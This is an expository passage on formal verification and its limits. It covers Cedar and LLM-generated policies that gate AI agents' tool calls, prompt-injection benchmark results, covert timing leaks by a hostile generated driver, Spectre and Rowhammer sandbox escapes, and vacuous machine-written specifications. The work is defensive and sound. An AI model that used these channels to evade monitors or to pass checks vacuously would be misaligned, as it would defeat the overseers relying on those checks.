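Organisations have many rules about who may do what and change them often, so they need a monitor that can apply new rules without a new proof each time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed the language Cedar for this purpose. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids actions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an application for managing task lists, where one rule permits users to do anything with lists they own and another forbids interns from creating lists. Before each sensitive operation, the application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which allows it if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

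Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that it has several properties, including:

- A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.
- The engine denies any request that no rule permits.
- The order of the rules does not affect the decision.
- Every function in the model finishes.
- If the validator, which checks rules before use, accepts a rule, then evaluating that rule never causes a type error.

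The last property matters for security because the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. If someone misspelled an attribute in a "forbid" rule, the engine could skip the rule and allow the request. The validator is meant to catch such mistakes in advance. Its proof makes up 4,686 of the project's 5,714 lines of proof.

In production, Amazon uses a separate version written in Rust instead of the Lean model. The Rust version is faster to develop and easier to maintain. It has 15,693 lines, compared with the model's 1,673, partly because it includes a parser and detailed error messages. There is no proof that the two versions always give the same answers. Instead, a program generates millions of random rules, requests and sets of data, passes them to both versions, and reports any difference in their answers.

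The generator first creates a description of the data, then data that fit it, then rules and requests about those data. Purely random inputs would be of little use, since most rules would refer to users or attributes that do not exist. Each group of tests runs for six hours a day. According to the Lean project, Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only when its model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date.

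These comparisons had found 10 bugs by 2024, and related tests of the Rust code had found 11 more. In one case, the Rust version accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are so rare.

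The tests also missed a mistake in the Rust version of the operator `in`, which checks whether a user belongs to a group. The mistake could have given the wrong people access, even though every theorem about the model was true. The developers fixed it, but the case shows that testing the production code provides weaker evidence than a proof. In the 2024 tests, the Rust engine typically took about 10 microseconds to decide a request, which is fast enough to check every action.

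Cedar is now also used to restrict AI agents' tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that checks each call against Cedar rules. Users can write the rules in ordinary language, which the system translates into Cedar. The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, but AWS notes that it covers only the calls that go through it. Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (December 2, 2026) reported on another Amazon service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls.

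Cedar's engine decides each request from the rules, the request and stored data. It keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot by itself apply a rule against sending a message after reading a file. The application would have to record that the agent had read a file and include that fact in the data. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) describes plans for NVIDIA's agent sandbox that include temporal policies, which concern the order of events. One of Raman's reasons for choosing Cedar is that software can compare two policies automatically.

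In the analysis described in *SymCert* (Torlak 2026), software translates the rules into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a request that would be a counterexample. To compare an old set of rules with a new one, for instance, the solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent. Torlak proved in Lean that the translation is correct, although users still have to trust the solver. Modelling and proving five analyses took her one working day. When she applied a demonstration tool to eight example applications, it found likely mistakes in the rules of three. Each query took under 60 milliseconds in total.

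### Policies written by a language model

Some monitors use a language model to write the policy. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a user states a rule in ordinary language, such as "the agent cannot send emails to addresses outside the company". A model writes a Python function that enforces the rule, and formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system resolves ambiguities, runs tests, and uses the verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets the conditions. When the agent later proposes an action, the function determines whether to allow it.

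The function needs facts about the action, such as the email's recipients. A language model extracts these from the agent's inputs and outputs while the agent runs. If hostile text causes that model to report the wrong recipient, the verified function can approve an email that violates the specification, even though the function itself is correct. The driver mediator avoids this weakness because it reads the values it needs directly from the kernel's request.

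Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against AI agents, such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Without a defence, 51.9% of the attacks on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, and the agents completed 42.1% of their tasks. With VeriGuard, the results depended on how the system responded to a violation:

| Response | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
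|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Inform the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Schneider's monitors can only halt the program, and halting made the agents useless in this test. Blocking a single call and letting the agent plan again stopped the attacks, and the agents completed about as much useful work as they did when nobody attacked them (61.7%).

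The results provide less evidence for the value of the proofs. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the rules also stopped every attack, though the agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. A proof might still exclude failures that the benchmark did not trigger, but only if the model has turned the user's rule into the right conditions, which Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to check.

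### What a run-time check still allows

A monitor that stops harmful actions cannot make a program do useful ones. A hostile driver could propose nothing, or keep requesting new information without ever submitting a command. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, limits on the number of attempts, or a backup driver. These measures restore service only if the backup works or a new version of the driver behaves better.

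Programs can also leak information through permitted actions. A driver that has handled secret data could encode it in short and long delays before its writes, and anyone who can measure the delays could decode it. Hu and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee. Choices that the specification leaves open can also leak data. If four queue slots are available, the driver's choice of slot can convey two bits to anyone who can observe the queue. Requiring the driver to use the lowest free slot would remove this choice, but it would also remove some of the freedom to optimise that made a generated driver attractive.

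The hardest cases are harmful actions that the policy permits. The driver mediator can detect a wrong write because the kernel's request gives an exact address. A request to tidy a folder is less precise, so a monitor can't detect a wrong deletion any better than a sandbox can. An agent with permission to send email could also send a colleague something false. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method because these depend on the meaning of what the model writes. Designers can still limit the damage by offering narrower actions. For example, if the agent can only move files to a recycle bin, the user can recover from a bad choice.

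## From the proved model to the running machine

The theorems behind proof checkers, sandboxes and mediators are about mathematical models. In a proof, the interpreter that halts a program before it writes to cell 12 is a set of definitions. The interpreter that protects a user is a file of machine code running on a physical chip. Several layers of software and hardware connect the two, and the guarantee carries over only if each layer behaves as the proof assumes:

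| Layer | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|
| Parser | It reads the program text as the proof does |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source program does |
| Assembler and linker | The finished file contains the instructions the compiler chose |
| Runtime and libraries | Memory allocation, arithmetic and file access work as modelled |
| Operating system and network | They respond only in ways the model allows |
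| Processor | Instructions have no effects beyond those in the model |
| Memory chips | A cell keeps its value until a program writes to it |

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, distinguishes components that have a formal model, such as a processor, from those that often have none, such as the linker. Although a model can be wrong, nobody can state a theorem about a component without one.

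### What CompCert's theorem covers

CompCert is a C compiler that its developers wrote and proved correct mostly in Rocq. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives its main theorem for a source program *S* and compiled code *C*:

> ∀*S* ∀*C* ∀*B*: (the compiler turns *S* into *C*, *S* has behaviour *B*, and *B* is not an error) ⇒ *C* has behaviour *B*

A program's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, and whether and how it stops. The theorem implies that if every behaviour of the source program meets a specification, so does every behaviour of the compiled code. The proof shows separately that each of the compiler's 15 passes preserves behaviour, so the whole sequence does too.

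The condition that *B* is not an error matters because C does not define what happens when a program writes outside an array. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives an example of a program that writes 1 to *t*[2], past the end of the array *t*. The write may land in unused space and do no harm. It may overwrite the function's return address, so that the processor jumps to address 1. Or the compiler may delete the write because nothing reads *t* afterwards. CompCert's theorem permits all three, so a user needs a separate proof that the source program has no such errors.

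The theorem also does not cover running time or memory use. Compiled code could therefore leak a secret key through its timing without violating the theorem. According to CompCert's manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimisation. The remaining 10% includes some early simplifications of the source program and the assembling and linking that outside tools perform.

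### Where testers found CompCert's faults

In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah published tests of C compilers using Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables, and compared their outputs. If one executable's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. They tested 11 compilers, reported more than 325 bugs, and found that every compiler sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

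CompCert was one of the 11 compilers tested. Its first wrong result came from a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. It returned 0 because CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, and −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which turned C text into the first language that the proof covered. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to include these conversions.

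Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The model did not include this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

The testers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of the compiler in about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for the proof, because Csmith concentrates on that part of a compiler and found many bugs there in GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

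Later bugs also lay outside the proof or in its models. The verified part of CompCert produces a data structure that describes the assembly code, and unverified code prints that structure as text. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, report that the printer put the arguments of some rare multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. In a variant of CompCert for another processor, the printer wrote "nand" as "and". The assembler could not catch either mistake, since the printed instructions were valid. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two pseudo-instructions (shorthand for several real ones) whose model did not record that they overwrite certain registers.

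Developers can extend the proof to cover such code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&amp;C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for reactor protection systems. Framatome's programs copy many small blocks of data, and CompCert relied on unverified code to turn each copy into machine instructions. That code was slow, but optimising it would have made an unproved part of the compiler more complicated. Berard and Kreckel wrote a proved replacement, which can also use wider copy instructions.

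### How CakeML compiles its own compiler

A verified compiler must itself be compiled. Rocq translates CompCert into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the executable. A bug in either tool could make CompCert behave differently from the function that was proved correct, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of no case in which Rocq's translator caused CompCert to produce wrong code.

CakeML avoids this step. It is a version of the programming language ML with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. Its developers produced the executable compiler by verified bootstrapping:

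1. They defined the compiler in HOL4 as a mathematical function, *compile*, and proved that it preserves the behaviour of every program.
2. HOL4 translated this function into a CakeML program *P* and proved that *P* computes *compile*.
3. HOL4 worked out *compile*(*P*) by logical inference. The result was a theorem, *compile*(*P*) = *b*, where *b* is a particular string of bytes.
4. The theorem from step 1 holds for every program, including *P*. The machine code *b* therefore behaves like *P*, which means that it computes *compile*.

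After this, users can run *b* directly without having to trust another compiler, because HOL4 did the translation as part of a proof. *Computational Logic* (2017) notes that this is possible because HOL4 can handle the compiler's full binary code. According to *Misquoted No More* (2026), CakeML can produce code for six processor architectures.

Users still have to trust HOL4 and the models of those processors. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that bootstrapping cannot remove the trust in the prover, because a faulty prover might prove itself correct. The machine also needs enough memory. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents a language for systems software that reuses much of CakeML's compiler. Its theorem guarantees that source and machine code perform the same input and output if the machine code has enough stack space (the memory that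 holds data for unfinished function calls).

### Checking each compilation

Proving a large existing compiler such as GCC correct would be a huge task. Translation validation checks the output of each compilation instead of proving the compiler itself. A validator receives the source program *S* and the compiled code *C*, and tries to show that they behave the same way.

Suppose a source program writes to *a*[*i*] only if 0 ≤ *i* and *i* ≤ 9. A compiler may replace the two comparisons with a single check that *i*, read as an unsigned number, is below 10. The validator uses a solver to search for a 32-bit value of *i* for which the two versions give different results. None exists, because a negative *i* read as unsigned is at least 2,147,483,648, so both versions reject it. If the compiler had mistakenly used a signed comparison, the solver would have found a counterexample such as *i* = −1.

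Any validator must reject some correct translations, and it may also have bugs. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler followed by a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. CompCert uses this combination internally to decide which values share a processor register. Unverified code computes an assignment, and a short proved check confirms that no two values needed at the same time share a register.

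Framatome applies a similar check before CompCert runs. Its engineers specify a control system as a diagram of blocks connected by signals, and a generator turns the diagram into C. A separate program checks that the blocks and connections in the C code match the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks whose results it needs. Framatome does not allow the generator and the checking program to share source code, because a fault common to both could hide an error.

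The best-known use of translation validation is on seL4, the verified kernel. The original proof covered its C code, so GCC was part of the trusted base. Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed GCC from that base in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). A decompiler converted the finished binary's machine instructions into mathematical functions, with a proof in HOL4 that the functions describe what the instructions do. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (2018), a memoir of HOL's creator, describes this technique. Another tool converted the C code into the same form, and solvers proved that each compiled function matches its source.

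Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, objected to the seemingly simpler option of using CompCert because its proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and nobody could be certain that the two rest on the same assumptions about C. Two correct proofs do not combine into one if they are based on different meanings of the program. Validation avoids that problem, but the developers have to repeat it for each new binary and trust the solvers.

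Many verification projects stop before they reach the running machine. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks generated C code against its specification. It uses Clang, an ordinary compiler, to interpret the C, and leaves users to ensure that their own compiler and settings do not change the program's behaviour.

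### A bug beneath a verified library

The Lean version of the compression library zlib shows what can go wrong after compilation. Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, ran the experiment, which de Moura describes in four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved the main properties. The fourth step, proving that a faster version is equivalent, was still under way in February 2026. The conversion took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026).

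The main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, holds only for data smaller than 1 GiB. De Moura explains that Claude needed some bound on the number of steps to complete its proof and chose one that was large enough, so the limit does not come from zlib. Slides from Lean in June 2026 give a later version in which the caller sets the maximum size.

In *Lean* (2026), a talk at the end of March, de Moura described the library as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The following month, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent test it, and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C version of zlib, so that the agent would not learn that anyone had verified the code and give up. The agent, also Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote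 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. The fuzzers executed the code about 105.8 million times and found four inputs that crashed it.

The crashes led to two bugs. The more serious was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for compiled Lean programs. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculates this sum in 64 bits, so any result of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

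> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read a file of almost any length into them. The extra data overwrites the memory that follows. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares a compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 triggers this heap buffer overflow.

The other bug was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives. That code reads a size from the file and requests that much memory without checking the size against the file's length. A tiny archive with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

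| Component | Status | What the fuzzers found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Proved | No memory errors |
| ZIP archive reader | No theorems | A crash when the declared size is too large |
| Lean's C++ runtime | Trusted | A heap buffer overflow |

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which is about mathematical functions on byte arrays. In Lean's logic, creating an array always succeeds. The theorem also covers decompression only for input that the compressor produced, and an attacker can supply a file made some other way. Much of the protection against malformed files came from Lean's type system, which prevents ordinary Lean code from reading outside an array even if no one has proved a theorem about that code.

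A modest specification for the archive reader, such as "never request more bytes than the file contains", would have exposed the second bug and stopped the malicious ZIP file from reaching the first. But the runtime bug would have remained, and kirancodes found that five lines of Lean can trigger it without a ZIP file. Version 4.28.1 fixed the runtime bug, according to its release notes of 14 April (Lean, 2026). The runtime now reports that it is out of memory, and related calculations stop the program if they overflow.

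### Where verified systems meet unverified code

De Moura expects verified components to fit together reliably, because each has a proof against a shared specification. This holds when both sides of an interface have proofs. In the zlib case, the code on the other side was unverified C++.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied such interfaces in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems that run across several machines: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

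| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

In Verdi, the connecting code did not encode clients' requests properly, so a client could hide an extra command inside a request. Verdi could also lose data if a machine crashed while replacing its saved state. Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but its connecting code used a protocol that allows duplicates. A duplicate could make the database violate the consistency property that had been proved.

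Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. Their testing toolkit, which targets the assumptions around the proof, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A list of assumptions therefore helps testers decide where to look. The databases that Agarwal and colleagues generated with language models also have a verified core with added software for sending messages, and the added software deserves the most testing.

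### Processors that run code the program never reaches

Even correct machine code depends on the hardware. Fetching a value from memory can take a processor hundreds of cycles. If a branch depends on that value, the processor guesses which way the branch will go and continues, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor.

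In January 2018 researchers disclosed a family of attacks, known as Spectre, that exploit these leftovers. Consider this program, where *a* is the ten-cell array and *b* is a large table:

```
1   if i < 0 or i ≥ 10, go to 4
2   v := a[i]
3   t := b[4096 × v]
4   stop
```

Necula and Lee's method would certify this program, since it reads *a*[*i*] only when *i* is a valid index. Suppose an attacker can choose *i*, and a secret value of 5 lies where *a*[12] would be:

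1. The attacker runs the program many times with valid indexes, so that the processor learns to expect line 2 after line 1.
2. The attacker clears *b* from the cache and runs the program with *i* = 12.
3. Before the comparison finishes, the processor guesses that the index is valid. It reads the secret 5 and fetches *b*[20480].
4. The comparison finishes, and the processor discards *v* and *t*. The entry from *b* stays in the cache.
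5. The attacker times a read from each possible position in *b*. The read at 20480 is fastest, which reveals that the secret is 5.

In the proof, line 2 is unreachable when *i* is 12, and the machine model has no cache. Theorems about what a program can modify still hold under this attack, because the processor never makes speculative writes permanent, but guarantees that a program cannot read a secret may fail.

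The masking used in software fault isolation offers some protection against the form of Spectre that exploits bounds checks. A bounds check is a branch, which the processor can mispredict, but the masking arithmetic works the same way during speculation. Linux uses a similar technique for some array accesses. However, another form of Spectre makes the processor mispredict the destination of a computed jump, so it speculatively runs code at a place the program would never jump to.

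McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that, on the hardware of the time, programming languages could not keep secrets from untrusted code in the same process. Chrome now places different websites in separate processes. Separate processes were not enough against Meltdown, a related attack disclosed at the same time as Spectre, because many Intel processors let a program speculatively read the kernel's memory before they enforced the rule against it.

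### Memory that changes without a write

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. Kim, Daly and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested (*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, 2014). For some modules, about 139,000 accesses to a row were enough.

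Almost every proof about software assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. RockSalt's proof, for example, assumes that the program's code doesn't change after the checker accepts it. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client, the kind of sandbox for which Morrisett and colleagues had built RockSalt. Their program passed Google's checker, then accessed memory in a pattern that flipped bits in its own code. A flipped bit could change which register a masked jump used, so that the program jumped to an address it had never masked.

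The checker had correctly accepted the original code, but that code changed before it ran, so a proof of the checker would not have prevented the attack. Google responded by forbidding an instruction that removes data from the cache, which made the attack harder. Seaborn and Dullien also used Rowhammer to alter the tables that control which memory a process may access, which gave them control of a Linux machine.

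### Whether a proof can apply to a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine behaves, because an algorithm is a logical structure and a program running on a computer is a physical process. A proof can establish with certainty what follows from a set of axioms. Axioms that define an abstract machine are true of it by definition, but axioms that describe a real processor are claims about the physical world, which only observation can support and which may be false.

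Take the instruction that stores 7 in *a*[3]. In an abstract machine, cell 3 contains 7 afterwards because the definition of "store" makes it so. On a real chip, cell 3 contains 7 if the circuits work, the power holds and nothing disturbs the charge. Proving more theorems about the abstract machine would not make any of these conditions true. Fetzer therefore allowed only a relative verification of real systems, which has the form

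> *A*₁ ∧ *A*₂ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ ⇒ every run of the machine satisfies the specification

where each *A* is an assumption about the tools, the surrounding software or the hardware.

Defenders of verification can accept this formula and still consider the proof valuable. Leroy writes that CompCert left some uncertainty but reduced the problem of trusting a whole compiler to trusting four things: the definitions of the two languages, the unverified parts of the compiler, the tools that built it, and Rocq. Each is easier to examine than the whole compiler, and engineers can remove some from the list. CompCert's developers have since verified much of its parser, and CakeML shows how to build a verified compiler without relying on an unverified one.

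If assumption *A*ᵢ fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that at least one assumption fails is no more than *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ. Five assumptions that each fail once in a thousand systems would leave at most a 1 in 200 chance of losing the guarantee. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, but the evidence suggests that proofs reduce the places where faults can occur. The tests of CompCert, the zlib conversion and the three distributed systems all found faults, but none was in a step that a proof had covered.

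The reply is weaker when an assumption is missing from the list. Before 2014, hardly anyone who verified software would have written down "reading one row of memory does not change another". The assumption was built into the definition of a machine state, in which only writes change memory. Most models also left out the cache, which was the same sort of assumption. Once researchers discover such an assumption, they can state it and sometimes prove things about it. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, for example, define what a processor may reveal through speculation in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). But a proof doesn't show whether its list of assumptions is complete, so Fetzer's objection still applies to any that nobody has thought of.

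Unproved assumptions matter more when the program comes from an opaque generator. Monniaux and Boulmé discount the known bugs in Rocq partly because CompCert's designers would not exploit them deliberately, and were very unlikely to do so by accident without inspection or testing catching it. A hostile generator may look for such bugs. An ordinary program would almost never access memory in the pattern that flips a bit, but Seaborn and Dullien deliberately wrote one that does. Low failure rates in normal use are therefore poor evidence that an assumption will hold against a program designed to break it.

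## When the specification is wrong

Even if every layer beneath a proof works as assumed, the program is only as good as its specification. Take this specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers, where *out* is the program's output:

> ∀*i* ∀*j*: 0 ≤ *i* < *j* < length(*out*) ⇒ *out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*j*]

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be larger than one that comes after it. It omits the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and any sound proof kernel will accept it.

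Language models make the same mistake. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated specification for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the result to be as long as the shortest list, but did not require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function that returned [9] would satisfy it.

### Kinds of specification error

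The specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition *P* describes the inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition *Q* describes how the output must relate to the input. For a program *C* that always finishes, a verifier checks that

> ∀*x*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*))

Either part can be wrong, and the formula can also omit something that matters:

| Error | Example for sorting | A program that satisfies it |
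|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Requires only that the output be in order | Returns an empty list |
| Vacuous | Assumes that the input has both no items and one item | Any program |
| Wrong parameter | Compares only the first digit of each number | Puts 19 before 12 |
| Excluded inputs | Assumes that no number occurs twice | Crashes on [3, 3] |
| Unstated property | Covers the output but no other effects | Sorts the list and deletes a file |

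A proof attempt exposes only some specification errors. If a specification demands too much, the proof fails and someone looks for the reason. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* ≥ 3 satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it because it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

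Weakening *Q* or narrowing *P* makes the formula easier to prove. An omitted property needs no proof, which is how the wrong key order in Philipp's SSH program went unnoticed.

A wrong parameter usually makes the proof fail, since a correct program does not meet a wrong requirement. The error can go unnoticed if the program contains the same mistake or if nobody finishes the proof. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a formal specification of the encryption scheme ML-KEM by the company Cryspen computed a different function from the official standard. The error had been there since the first version, in August 2024. The developers had set their proof tool to assume that the code matched the specification, so the tool never checked. Cryspen has published a response to the series.

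### The SP1 Hypercube proofs

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct, runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it executed the program correctly. Others can check the evidence without rerunning the program. Ethereum, for example, could use such evidence to confirm blocks of transactions. Each piece of evidence covers one run, whereas the Lean proofs discussed here are about SP1 itself.

SP1 runs programs written for RISC-V processors. It records each instruction it executes as a row of numbers in a table. The documentation of *SP1 Lean*, a project that verifies SP1, describes how arithmetic constraints on a row are meant to force the right result. For an addition, they force one entry to equal the sum of two others. If a constraint were missing, a dishonest operator could enter a false result and still produce valid evidence for it. The theorem for each instruction therefore has this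 form:

> ∀*r* ∀*s*: (row *r* satisfies the constraints and matches state *s*) ⇒ SP1 and the RISC-V specification give the same next state

In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had proved such theorems in Lean. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* listed 62 instructions and described them as the entire core of the system. Succinct's launch announcement, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, called the work "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints".

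Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation in May, compared the announcement with the proofs. He found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions:

| Instructions | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | The theorem for SLTI is vacuous |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | The theorem for JALR excludes valid inputs; LUI and AUIPC have no theorem |
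| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs about loads are unfinished, and four of these also use the wrong width; LD has no theorem |

The JALR instruction adds a constant to the number in a register and jumps to the resulting address. RISC-V requires the processor to clear the last bit of the sum before it jumps, so a sum of 1,001 leads to address 1,000. SP1 left out that step, so it rejected the jump when it checked whether the address, still 1,001, was a multiple of 4.

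The theorem for JALR assumed that the sum before clearing was a multiple of 4, which excluded every input that SP1 handled wrongly. According to a comment in the code, the assumption would be provable from the constraints in a newer version of SP1. But proving it would not have exposed the fault, because the theorem covers only rows that satisfy the constraints, and no row for the sum 1,001 does. To find the fault by proof, the developers would have had to try to prove the converse, that SP1 accepts every correct step, which was outside the project's scope.

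A standard set of tests for RISC-V processors revealed the problem. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, failing those for JALR and FENCE, an instruction it has never implemented. The JALR fault affected the product, because SP1 crashed when producing evidence for a valid program that made such a jump. An attacker might have used the crash to interrupt a service, but not to obtain evidence for a false result. Compilers almost never generate these jumps. Succinct fixed the fault in version 6.1.0.

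**SLTI** tests whether the number in a register is less than a constant. SP1 handles it in the same table as a related instruction, SLTU, and one entry in each row is 1 for SLTI and 0 for SLTU. The developers had copied text from the SLTU proof, and Lean automatically added that proof's assumption that the entry is 0 to the SLTI theorem. The theorem therefore applied only to rows in which the entry was both 0 and 1. No such row exists, so Lean would have accepted any conclusion. SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone corrected the copied text.

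The load instructions LH and LHU read two bytes from memory, and LW and LWU read four, but their theorems compared SP1 with a specification that reads only one. If memory holds the two-byte hexadecimal number 1234, a one-byte read returns only 34. The proofs of these four theorems, and of those for the one-byte loads LB and LBU, also relied on `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. Gunton reports no fault in how SP1 executes loads, but the proofs do not show that it executes them correctly.

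Each theorem also covers only one instruction. Succinct had disclosed in its announcement that the project assumed, without proof, that SP1 connects the tables correctly and keeps memory consistent between instructions. Gunton recommends combining the results into a few theorems about the whole system, because readers struggle to work out what many small theorems prove together. He also wants developers to record which versions of the code and the RISC-V specification they used, and to rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. The SP1 proofs do not identify which version of SP1 they cover.

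### How much an accepted program establishes

Research on machine-written proofs often reports what percentage of programs a verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this figure hides three possible points of failure, which they call surfaces:

- **Acceptance:** does the verifier accept the program and its proof?
- **Binding:** does the proved claim refer to the specification?
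- **Fidelity:** does the specification capture what the user asked for?

A function that should return the largest number in a list illustrates the difference between binding and fidelity. Binding fails if a specification file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect` but the function has no postcondition, because Dafny then accepts the function without ever using `MaxCorrect`. Fidelity fails if the function does promise `MaxCorrect` but that condition requires only a number that is at least 0. The function can then return 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and still pass.

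To test binding, they wrote a program that examines the text of each postcondition. Let *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ be a function's postconditions, and let *D* be the set of conditions and functions that the specification file defines. The function passes if

> *n* ≥ 1 and ∃*i* ∃*d* ∈ *D*: *d* occurs in *E*ᵢ

The check takes less than 10 milliseconds but is crude. It rejects a meaningful postcondition if the programmer wrote it out in full instead of naming a condition from the file, and it accepts a named condition that is always true.

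In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for three collections of Python exercises, attempting each exercise ten times. The prompt came from an earlier system by Li and colleagues.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
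| Accepted programs that pass the binding test | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, Dafny proved only basic facts, such as that the program finishes, and not that its answers were right. Many of the answers were right, but the evidence for that came from testing, in which 92.6% of the attempts at HumanEval passed the benchmark's standard tests.

The model followed the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition, so these figures do not show that it tried to avoid proving anything. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate. Their experiment used one model and one style of prompt, so other systems may do much better on binding.

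Their second experiment tested fidelity, using a system of their own that rejects any program that fails the binding test. It wrote Rust programs for two other collections. Some of its fully verified programs still failed tests that the system had not seen:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed the tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

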